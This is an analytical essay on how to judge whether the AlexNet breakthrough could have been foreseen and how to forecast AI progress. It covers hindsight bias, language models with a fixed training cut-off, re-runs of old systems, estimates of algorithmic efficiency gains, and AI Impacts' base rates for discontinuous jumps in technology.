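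The best-supported remedy for hindsight bias is to "consider the opposite", which means explaining how a different outcome could have happened. In one study, physicians read a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Those who first gave a reason each competing diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias, though some remained. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it, but they pooled different methods, which could have hidden the effect of one that works.

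Roese and Vohs recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives. If people struggle to think of a tenth way AlexNet could have failed, they may take the difficulty as a sign that failure was unlikely.

Imagining alternatives too vividly causes the opposite problem. Tetlock and Lebow (2017) studied professional observers of world politics in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, first published in 2001. Those committed to a general theory of history tended to reject the idea that events could easily have gone another way. But when experts put effort into exploring alternative histories, they risked giving too much probability to too many of them.

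Adding up the probabilities exposes this mistake. Suppose someone considers what might first have stopped AlexNet from winning in 2012, and gives a 30% chance to Fei-Fei Li abandoning ImageNet, 25% to Nvidia dropping CUDA, 25% to Krizhevsky turning the project down and 30% to a rival doing better. Each estimate may seem reasonable alone, but they add up to 110%, when the total should be 100% with the chance of AlexNet winning included.

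### What people believed before 2012

Fischhoff's review suggests that reconstructing how things looked before the outcome might help. For deep learning, this means reading what people wrote before the autumn of 2012. Later histories are a poor substitute because historians choose their subjects by what works in their own time. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, points out that a history of AI written in the 1980s would have emphasised theorem proving and expert systems, while one written in the early 2000s would have given more space to support vector machines and probability theory. A history written in the 2020s has to be mostly about neural networks.

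Teaching materials show what the field took for granted. *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes an introductory lecture at Oxford in 2000, which concluded that search and knowledge representation were two important ingredients of AI. The third edition of the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, published at the end of 2009, covered neural networks in one section of a chapter on learning. It described support vector machines as the most popular method when one has no special knowledge of a problem.

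Some funders took neural networks seriously enough to make small investments in them years before AlexNet, so a history in which everyone had given up on the approach is too simple. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began to fund a programme on neural computation led by Hinton, and in 2009 DARPA invited proposals for research on deep learning.

By this standard, only part of the usual story of 2012 rests on records made at the time, such as the ImageNet results and Nvidia's share price. The mentor's warning to Fei-Fei Li and Nvidia's refusal to give Hinton a free GPU come from people's memories. Hindsight bias would lead people to remember the breakthrough as predictable, but the winners also have a reason to exaggerate how much others doubted them, because doubt makes their success more impressive. These errors push in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

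Recorded forecasts are better evidence because the forecaster could not change them later. Moravec's 1998 estimate, for example, has a date and a number. At the end of 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wrote on his blog that he still expected human-level AI to arrive most likely around 2025, with an average estimate of 2028. Both men took AI progress seriously when few others did, and people often cite them as proof that someone predicted it.

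People cite some early AI forecasts as proof of foresight because they later came true. They don't cite the failed ones this way. Communications of the ACM recounts that Edmund Berkeley forecast in a popular 1949 book that computers would quickly match the human brain, and in 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. With enough forecasters, somebody will probably be right by luck. If 20 people each choose one of ten five-year periods at random, the chance that at least one chooses correctly is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

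A forecaster can avoid this by first fixing the list of people, such as everyone who answered a particular survey, and only then checking who was right. It also matters what they were right about. Moravec's success is some evidence that extrapolating the price of computing works, but not that forecasters can predict which method will win or when.

### Language models that stop at a certain date

A newer way to recover a past point of view is to use a language model trained only on text written before a certain date. The model has no information about what happened next, so researchers can test how likely or unlikely it rates later events.

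Telling an ordinary model to ignore later events does not remove its hindsight. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only what anyone could have known before January 2023. The models did much better on questions settled before their training data ended than on those settled afterwards, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. Models trained to reason at length were worse at ignoring what they knew, even though their written reasoning showed slightly fewer signs of that knowledge.

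The gap could have arisen because the later questions were harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the end of 2024. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. The two models performed similarly on questions whose answers could not have been in either one's training data.

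Leaked knowledge does not always matter. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) tested a model that read central-bank documents to help estimate current economic figures, and found that the model's memory of past outcomes did not measurably improve its forecasts. The effect seems to depend on how famous the events are. In Li and colleagues' tests, the instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics. AlexNet is one of the most written-about results in AI, so a modern model's opinion on whether it was foreseeable is very weak evidence.

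The alternative is to train a model from scratch on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text published before 1931. Its output expresses doubt that there will be a second world war and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railways, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model trained on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from 1700 to 1913.

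Luo and colleagues then measured how surprising the model found descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The score is

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes

where P is the probability that the model gives to the exact wording. Models trained on historical text became more surprised by events after their cut-off dates, while an ordinary modern model was about equally surprised by events from every period. Talkie's developers found a similar rise, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, followed by a plateau, in a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*.

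However, the probability that a language model assigns to a description depends on the wording as well as on how likely the event seemed. A model trained on text up to 1913 may assign a low probability to a description of a moon landing because it uses unfamiliar words, even if people at the time thought the journey was likely. A fairer test would compare events that happened with similar events that did not, with both described in the vocabulary of the period.

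Later knowledge can also leak into the training data. Luo and colleagues report that the historical model talkie correctly named the US president of 1936, although its data should have ended in 1930, and that another historical model produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". For modern models, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) finds that the real cut-off can be a few months later than the one the developer states, and recommends the release date as a safer limit.

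Models with cut-offs in the years just before 2012 would be the most useful for studying the history of deep learning. The 12 models in *DatedGPT* (2026) have yearly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024, which is too late for AlexNet, but they could help with later developments such as GPT-3. Luo and colleagues mention other series that go back to 2000. Most were built for finance, but someone could still ask a model with a 2011 cut-off how likely neural networks were to win an image-recognition contest, and ask the same about rival methods.

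A low answer would be hard to interpret, because these models are small and might miss what a well-informed person in 2011 could have worked out. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of its date-limited models as a conservative lower bound. A good forecast from such a model would be easier to interpret, because the information behind it must have existed at the time.

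### Similar projects that failed

A history of one success also leaves out the projects that had similar advantages and failed. The closest match is the boom in neural network chips in the late 1980s and 1990s. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip designers, lists more than a dozen of these systems, from Intel, IBM, Siemens, Philips, Texas Instruments and others. Their makers hoped to use them for translation, speech and image recognition, and self-driving cars. Some designs resembled modern AI chips. The Swiss MANTRA I, for example, had a grid of up to 40 by 40 processors for matrix operations. Commercial use of neural networks grew quickly only two decades later, on chips made for video games.

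Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build parallel computers for AI. It designed the machines around logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stated facts and rules. Over ten years the project produced working parallel computers but few commercial results, and in 1992 the government offered the software to anyone who wanted it. The US Strategic Computing programme, which began partly in response, spent about $1 billion over a similar period and mostly relied on expert systems.

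| | Fast parallel hardware | Large labelled dataset | Neural networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | Yes, for its time | No | No | No take-off |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | Yes, for its time | No | Very few | No take-off |
| Neural-network chips, 1990s | Yes, for their time | No | Yes | No take-off |
| ImageNet contests, 2010 and 2011 | Available | Yes | No entries | No take-off |
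| AlexNet, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Take-off |

None of the failures had everything that AlexNet had, so they are consistent with the claim that each of the three factors was necessary, and they don't refute the claim that the three together were sufficient. The ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011 are particularly informative because the GPUs, the photographs and backpropagation were all available, and the lack of a team willing to try them together caused a delay of only two years.

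But the column headings are taken from the 2012 case. An observer in 1990 would not have known to include a million labelled photographs, and would probably have listed parallel hardware, a learning method and commercial interest. The neural-network chips had all three and still failed. Similarly, a forecaster who says today that everything is in place for the next jump may be leaving out a requirement that will become clear only in hindsight.

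The phrase "for its time" has the same weakness as saying that the time was ripe. The 1990s chips were probably too slow, but unless someone specified beforehand what speed would be enough, supporters of the theory can say that every failure had too little compute and every success had enough.

These cases also can't show how often projects with the right ingredients succeed, because people remember expensive national programmes, while many smaller failures probably left no published record. All the grants one agency awarded in a given year would be a fairer sample.

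### Independent discoveries

If several teams reach the same result separately, losing any one of them would probably have made little difference. Gwern's belief that deep learning was nearly inevitable would therefore be easier to accept if other groups had been close behind Toronto. At least one group was ahead of Toronto in some respects.

In 2011, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland used GPUs to train a convolutional network, now known as DanNet, of the same general type as AlexNet. It won contests in recognising Chinese handwriting and traffic signs. In the traffic-sign contest, a group of these networks had an error rate of 0.54%, compared with 1.16% for people. So GPU-trained networks were winning image contests a year before AlexNet, without ImageNet or the Toronto team.

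DanNet did not change the field the way AlexNet did. Its contest covered only 43 types of traffic sign, so a sceptic could accept the result and still doubt that neural networks would work on ordinary photographs. This suggests that ImageNet mattered partly because it persuaded people. Without the Toronto group, a similar network might have won the ImageNet contest within a few years, but the Swiss results alone don't show that the field would have changed direction.

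Speech recognition is another early success. After the work in Toronto in 2009, Microsoft researchers reported in 2011 that a deep network had cut the error rate on a standard test of telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. By 2012 groups at Google and IBM had similar results. These results are less independent than they look, because students from Hinton's group had worked at these companies and brought the method with them. But none of the results relied on ImageNet, so they show that deep learning could succeed without it.

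The teams also shared ideas and equipment. Krizhevsky and his colleagues cited the Swiss group's papers, both groups used Nvidia's GPUs, and everyone used backpropagation. Having several teams protects against one of them failing, but not against the loss of something they all need. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success if suitable GPUs arrive in time, and no chance otherwise. If they do arrive, the chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If there is only an 80% chance of that, the overall chance of success falls to 70%, and adding teams can't raise it above 80%.

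Google's 2012 network, which ran without GPUs, partly answers this concern. Together, the cases make it unlikely that deep learning depended on one team, one dataset or one type of chip. They are weaker evidence about what would have happened without cheap computing or backpropagation, because they all relied on both.

Schmidhuber's history traces the methods much further back. It credits Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, in Soviet Ukraine, with the first working deep networks in 1965, and describes a 1971 network with eight layers, as many as AlexNet. Seppo Linnainmaa published the method now known as backpropagation in 1970, 16 years before Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularized it. If this is right, several people found the central ideas decades before they became useful, and a lack of these ideas was not what held the field back. Schmidhuber notes that compute in the late 1960s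 cost billions of times more than it does today.

Schmidhuber has a personal stake in this history, and he acknowledges that writing it might seem a conflict of interest because he gives his own team's work a prominent place. He argues that the most cited neural networks build on that work. The same concern applies to Hinton, LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, who tell the standard story and gained reputations from the events they describe. In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog reviewed more than 40 works on the history of machine learning and found that popular histories by practitioners tend to give too much space to the author's own past and can spread false claims.

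A reader can deal with part of this problem by separating claims about dates from claims about importance. Anyone can check whether a 1971 paper describes an eight-layer network, whoever points it out. It is much harder to check whether that paper influenced anyone in 2012, and participants in the history have the most to gain or lose from that judgement.

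## Testing a causal story by re-running old systems

A 1971 paper can prove that somebody had trained an eight-layer network by then, but not how much any one idea contributed to the results. Researchers can often measure that by rebuilding the old system and changing one factor, which they can't do with a war or an election.

Some tests run new software on old hardware and old software on new hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a "time leap" test of SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Its designers ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so software and hardware improvements had helped about equally over the two decades.

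Hernandez and Brown, whose results Ho and colleagues summarise, ran a similar test on AlexNet. They rebuilt later image-recognition networks and found that the best needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. If the compute that a given sum buys doubles every two years, a 44-fold saving equals about 11 years of hardware progress. By this rough estimate, someone with the later methods and the ImageNet photographs could have matched AlexNet on hardware from about 2001. This counts against Gwern's view that better ideas could not have sped up progress much. But researchers probably needed fast chips to discover many of those methods, so the result does not show that anyone could have found them in 2001.

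### LeCun's digit reader, 33 years later

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to recognize handwritten digits from postal codes. The original had 9,760 weights and was trained on 7,291 small greyscale images. Training took three days on a workstation, while Karpathy's version took about 90 seconds on a laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank images from a later, larger collection of handwritten digits to the same size. LeCun's network misclassified 102 of 2,007 test images, and the rebuild misclassified 82.

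Karpathy then added later methods one after another without making the network bigger. Separately, he trained the rebuild on about seven times as many images, then combined the later methods with the larger training set.

| Version | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|
| Rebuild of the 1989 network | 82 |
| Adding a modern measure of error for training | 87 |
| Also adding a modern rule for adjusting the weights | 72 |
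| Also shifting training images by up to a pixel | 43 |
| Also adding dropout and a simpler type of neuron | 32 |
| Rebuild with more data and no later methods | 54 |
| Later methods and more data | 24 |

The extra data removed 28 errors from the old design but only eight from the modernised one. The number of errors the data accounts for therefore depends on the design, which is a problem for any history that gives each factor a fixed share of the credit. The proportions are steadier. Later methods alone left 39% of the errors and more data alone left 66%. Multiplying these proportions predicts about 21 errors with both changes, close to the 24 that Karpathy found.

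The order of the changes matters too. When Karpathy added the modern error measure by itself, the test result got slightly worse because the network began to memorise its training images. A researcher who tried only that change in 1989 might have dropped it.

The rebuild shows that a 1989 workstation could have supported a much better digit reader, although the modernised version would have taken nearly twelve days to train. It cannot show how long researchers in 1989 would have taken to discover the methods, because Karpathy already knew which ones had worked since then. He also checked the same test images after each change, which can slightly inflate the final score. Eventually he ran out of useful methods. Several important later inventions help mainly in much larger networks, and a miniature Transformer for images did worse than the old design. He concluded that further gains would need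 a bigger network, and therefore a faster computer.

### His forecast for 2055

Karpathy then imagined how a visitor from 2055 would see the networks of 2022, assuming that the lessons of his exercise "remain invariant in time". He expected neural networks to look much the same, but models and datasets to be about ten million times larger. People would train the best models of 2022 in about a minute on a personal device. Changing some details of a 2022 model would roughly halve its errors, and more data would help modestly, but further gains would need more computing power.

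For this to come true, several things must hold:

- Researchers must go on training layered networks by gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of weights. They have done so since 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy expected this to last another ten years, though he pointed out that the Transformer did not exist ten years earlier.
- Models and datasets must keep growing. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the size of the dataset, so if both grow ten-million-fold, compute grows by a factor of 10^14, or about 2.7 times a year for 33 years. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate of 4.1 times a year for notable models, which is faster. But LeCun's group started from a single workstation, which left far more room to grow by spending more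 than today's AI companies have.
- Hardware, data and methods must all keep improving together. Karpathy told Patel that no one of them had been "winning too much", which means that a halt in any of them would matter.
- Training a network from scratch on a fixed task must remain a good way to measure progress. Karpathy doubted this himself, and expected people in 2055 to ask one enormous network for help in plain English. ChatGPT's users were doing that by the end of 2022. A digit reader also gave no hint of the reinforcement learning behind much of the progress since then.

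Karpathy has since reported, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, that he matched GPT-2 in three hours for about $73. OpenAI trained that language model in 2019 over seven days for about $43,000, so the cost had fallen about 600-fold, or by a factor of 2.5 a year. If a leading model of 2022 cost $10 million to train (an invented figure), the same rate of decline would bring the cost down to $10 in about 2037, well before his date.

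The rate may not hold, however. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by a member of the Gundlach team, breaks down the savings in an earlier remake of GPT-2, which cost $672 in 2024. Cheaper hardware accounts for about a tenfold saving, better data and better use of it for about threefold, and more efficient software for a little over twofold, though the software figure could be anywhere from negligible to fairly large. The largest part of the saving came from falling chip prices, and a re-run cannot show whether they will keep falling.

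### How much better algorithms saved

To compare methods across many language models, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If a model trained the old way with compute C performs as well as one trained the new way with C/5, the gain is 5.

Ho and colleagues estimated this gain from published results instead of re-running old systems. They fitted a scaling law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with methods improving by a constant percentage every year. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, that trend implies a 22,000-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues quote the same figure, but for 2012 to 2023.

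Ho and colleagues themselves called this extrapolation naive. They had not directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and they warned that some innovations might help only at certain scales. They also found it hard to separate the effects of algorithms from those of compute, because developers had usually improved both at once.

Another problem with using published results is that companies choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, as Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Suppose a company with excellent algorithms can get market-leading results with a modest dataset, while a rival with poor algorithms needs an enormous one to get similar results. An analyst who cannot see the difference in algorithms will conclude that data barely matters, and will then credit too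 much of the improvement over time to better algorithms. If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most data, the analyst will credit too little of the improvement to algorithms.

Whitfill compared estimates of the exponent that describes how fast loss falls as data grows. It is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so the estimated rate could be about nine times too high. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass estimate because the studies differ in many other ways, and recommends experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithms themselves.

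### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. For example, a newer type of neuron reduced it by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of marking each word's position reduced it by a factor of 1.44.

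They also trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory. At this small scale, the modern Transformer with all its improvements had a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM. Some innovations were too hard to test, including better datasets and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Adding published estimates for these brings the total gain to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold figure is still about 290 times larger.

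Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 instead of 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues explain the difference with a car analogy. A modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than the Model T did, because the parts don't fit together. Someone who tested each part this way would overrate all of them. The same caution applies to historical arguments that deep learning would have failed without a certain ingredient. Imagining 2012 without GPUs but with everything else unchanged may exaggerate their importance, because researchers without GPUs would have designed their networks differently.

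### How a gain can grow with compute

The missing factor of 290 could come from methods whose advantage increases with scale. This can happen even if nobody improves the method after inventing it. Suppose that the error of an old design and a new one, measured above the floor that neither can go below, follows these two power laws:

old design: error = C^(−1/4)

new design: error = C^(−1/3)

With one unit of compute, the two designs have the same error. To cut that error to a tenth, the old design needs 10,000 units and the new one needs 1,000, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10. The gain is larger for lower errors.

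| Error to reach | Compute, old design | Compute, new design | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1/100 | 100 million | 1 million | 100 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1,000 |

If the old design has exponent a and the new one has exponent b, the gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b), where C is the compute used by the old design. When the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale.

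Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes to see which case applied. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the gain grows roughly as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. They measured a gain of 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute of a leading model in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the gain is about 77. Ho and colleagues had estimated the Transformer's gain at only 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7.

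By contrast, a Transformer with four components changed back to older forms had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's, so the newer components saved a similar factor at every scale.

The gain from one other change, a switch between scaling rules, also depended on scale. The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 implied that developers with more compute should use most of it for larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that models and datasets should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. The two rules give similar results at moderate scale but diverge at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues used the formulas to calculate the gain from switching, assuming that developers had followed the first rule and then the second.

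Extended to the compute of notable models in 2023, the gains are:

| Change | Gain | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. This share is calculated with logarithms because gains multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The total reconstructed gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000, and better data or errors in either estimate could explain the difference.

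### Why a trend against time can mislead

Suppose developers adopt the new design from the example above, and their training runs grow a thousandfold every five years, from a thousand units to a million and then a billion. An analyst who compares each model with the old design will record gains of 10, 100 and 1,000. On a plot of these gains over time, algorithms will seem to improve tenfold every five years, even though the design has not changed since the first model. If training runs stop growing at a billion units, the gain will stay at 1,000 and the trend will end without warning.

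Forecasters often multiply compute growth by efficiency growth to get "effective compute". Someone who expects a shortage of chips or electricity might lower only their estimate of compute growth. If most gains from algorithms depend on scale, efficiency growth should fall too, and the forecast will be too high. A sudden increase in compute would instead make the methods developers already use more valuable, which could contribute to a capability jump without any new discovery.

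We can't tell from past data how large these effects are, because compute grew throughout the period. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses an earlier version of the Gundlach results, which extrapolated further and gave a total efficiency gain of 21,400-fold. If compute had stayed at 10^18 operations, the gain would have been 155-fold. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, and almost all the gain would have come from the single change from LSTMs to Transformers.

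Forethought doesn't conclude that progress must slow if compute stops growing. The lower historical rate is a reason to expect slower progress, but there may be more methods that work only at very large scale than people have found so far, and past rates are weak evidence about them. Both arguments are reasonable, so a forecast for a world with flat compute should have a wider range than one that assumes compute keeps growing as it has.

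The choice of baseline also changes the apparent rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage. Forethought cites later work in which the advantage over ordinary Transformers does grow with scale, so the true growth rate for that comparison is probably above zero. A forecaster who reads that algorithms improve by some percentage a year should check which baseline the figure uses.

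These results also bear on whether breakthroughs are inevitable. A method becomes harder to miss when its advantage grows with compute. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by so much that somebody would soon notice. But such a method can look worthless in a small experiment, so researchers may discard it years before computers are fast enough to show its value. Both effects make the date of discovery depend on the growth of compute, much as Moravec assumed, but neither helps predict which methods will scale.

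### How far to trust the experiments

The largest models in the scaling experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. The conclusions about 2023 depend on extending two fitted lines far beyond these models, which greatly magnifies small errors in the slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two main changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the claim that a few changes dominate is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

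The test may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for both, but they acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM's exponent.

Anson Ho, who led the earlier estimate, replied in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He called Whitfill's objection potentially devastating to his figure and thought the experiments gave real support to scale dependence. But he criticised the earlier version for "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", and argued that better training data may explain much of the gain. He also observed that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain but scale-dependent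 methods cannot easily account for.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tested the data explanation with another re-run. Patel and Han trained publicly documented model designs from 2019 to 2025 on public datasets from the same period, including old designs on new data and new designs on old data. With 10^19 operations, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. Using both gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold, which again overstates the combined gain.

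Patel and Han scored their models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and a model can do well on these because its training data resembles the questions. They also think that careful data selection may matter less for large models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* raises a different objection, that much of the apparent gain from data came from using it better. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 by repeating the same text many times, which wastes compute. The improvement in data quality alone may have been only two- to fourfold.

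The same follow-up examines a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, with the data held constant. Efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year, close to what the Gundlach experiments imply at that scale. For 2019 to 2023, however, the estimated gain is 6.77-fold based on the contest and only 2.85-fold based on the experiments, so the close match over the longer period may be partly luck.

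| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Published results, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1-fold |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Old and new designs and data, at small scale | 1.57-fold |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Speed contest with fixed model size and data | 1.6-fold |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement, including later stages of training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

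*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of how long compute needs take to halve, all between six and eight months. One is the fit by Ho and colleagues, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling prices of open models. The estimates measure different things, so their agreement is weak evidence for any of them.

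The small experiments give the lowest rates. Scale dependence could explain this, but so could the experiments' omission of synthetic data and the later stages of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined released models but found too few starting points of different sizes to test for scale dependence. Distinguishing between these explanations would require repeating the experiments with far more compute and including synthetic data and the later stages of training.

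## Counting past jumps to get a base rate

Re-running an old system can show how much a new method contributed, but not how often such gains arrive suddenly. To estimate how often they do, a forecaster can count jumps in a reference class, the set of past cases to which a new case is compared. The base rate is the share of those cases in which a jump happened, or the number of jumps per year. The history of AI is short, so most counts use other technologies.

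### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts measures a jump as a discontinuity, the number of years of earlier progress that arrived at once. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the calculation:

discontinuity = (new value − previous value) / earlier progress per year − years since the previous value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year and now stands at 800. It has gained 100 years' worth of progress in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the formula subtracts the time that passed, a field that makes no progress for a century and then catches up with its old trend in a day has a discontinuity of zero.

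The winning ImageNet error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% for AlexNet in 2012 (without extra training images). The error fell by 2.4 points in the first year and 9.4 in the second, so AlexNet's discontinuity is 9.4/2.4 − 1, or about 3 years.

But equal drops in the error rate probably don't represent equal progress, since cutting the error from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error, which seemed more likely to change steadily.

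| Measure | Change, 2010–2011 | Change, 2011–2012 | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (percentage points) | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4 years |
| 1 / error rate | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6 years |

The earlier trend has only two points, so a small change in either would greatly alter the result. If the 2011 winner had scored 27.2% instead of 25.8%, the logarithmic measure would give 13 years. The 2012 runner-up also did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so the older methods may have been stalling. If so, the 2011 improvement overstates the trend, and these figures understate AlexNet's lead.

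### Why the most famous jump in AI scores so low

Later contest results help to explain the low score. The figures below come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* and a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winning error rate | Cut from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
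| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |

AlexNet's improvement was unusually large compared with the previous year's, but the winners of 2014 and 2015 each cut the error by a larger proportion. The main change in 2012 was a faster rate of progress, and the size of a discontinuity reflects only the first step of such a change. Some of the later speed came from extra effort, since 24 teams entered in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined.

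The score also depends on how fast the field was already improving. If the error rate had been falling by only 0.1 points a year before 2012, the same result from AlexNet would have been a discontinuity of 93 years. The score doesn't measure importance either, because the formula uses only the error rate and leaves out the fact that AlexNet changed the direction of a whole field.

A count of century-sized jumps can't give a forecaster the probability of "another AlexNet", because the count would not include AlexNet. Three to six years can still be a long time in AI. GPT-3 was the best-known language model six years before the mathematical proofs of late 2026.

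### The AI Impacts count

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the price of books. The researchers collected around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs, then pursued those with usable data. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if, in a researcher's judgement, it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

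| | At least 10 years | Large | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events caused the 14 large and robust jumps, because one event can affect several trends. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
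- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of the First World War
- the first intercontinental missile
- a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier materials

The study gives several base rates for large, robust jumps:

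| What the rate describes | Rate |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one such jump | 32% |
| Jumps per trend per year | 0.1% |
| New data points that were such jumps | 1.4% |
| Share of all progress that arrived in such jumps | 14% |

These rates are compatible because a jump is rare in any one year but produces a lot of progress when it happens. Forecasters can use the yearly rate to predict what will happen by a certain date, and the 14% to predict whether a field will reach a certain level by a jump or by smaller steps.

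The 0.1% is an average of the rates for separate trends. Pooling the years from all the trends gives a lower rate, about 0.02%, because a few trends go back thousands of years with very little data.

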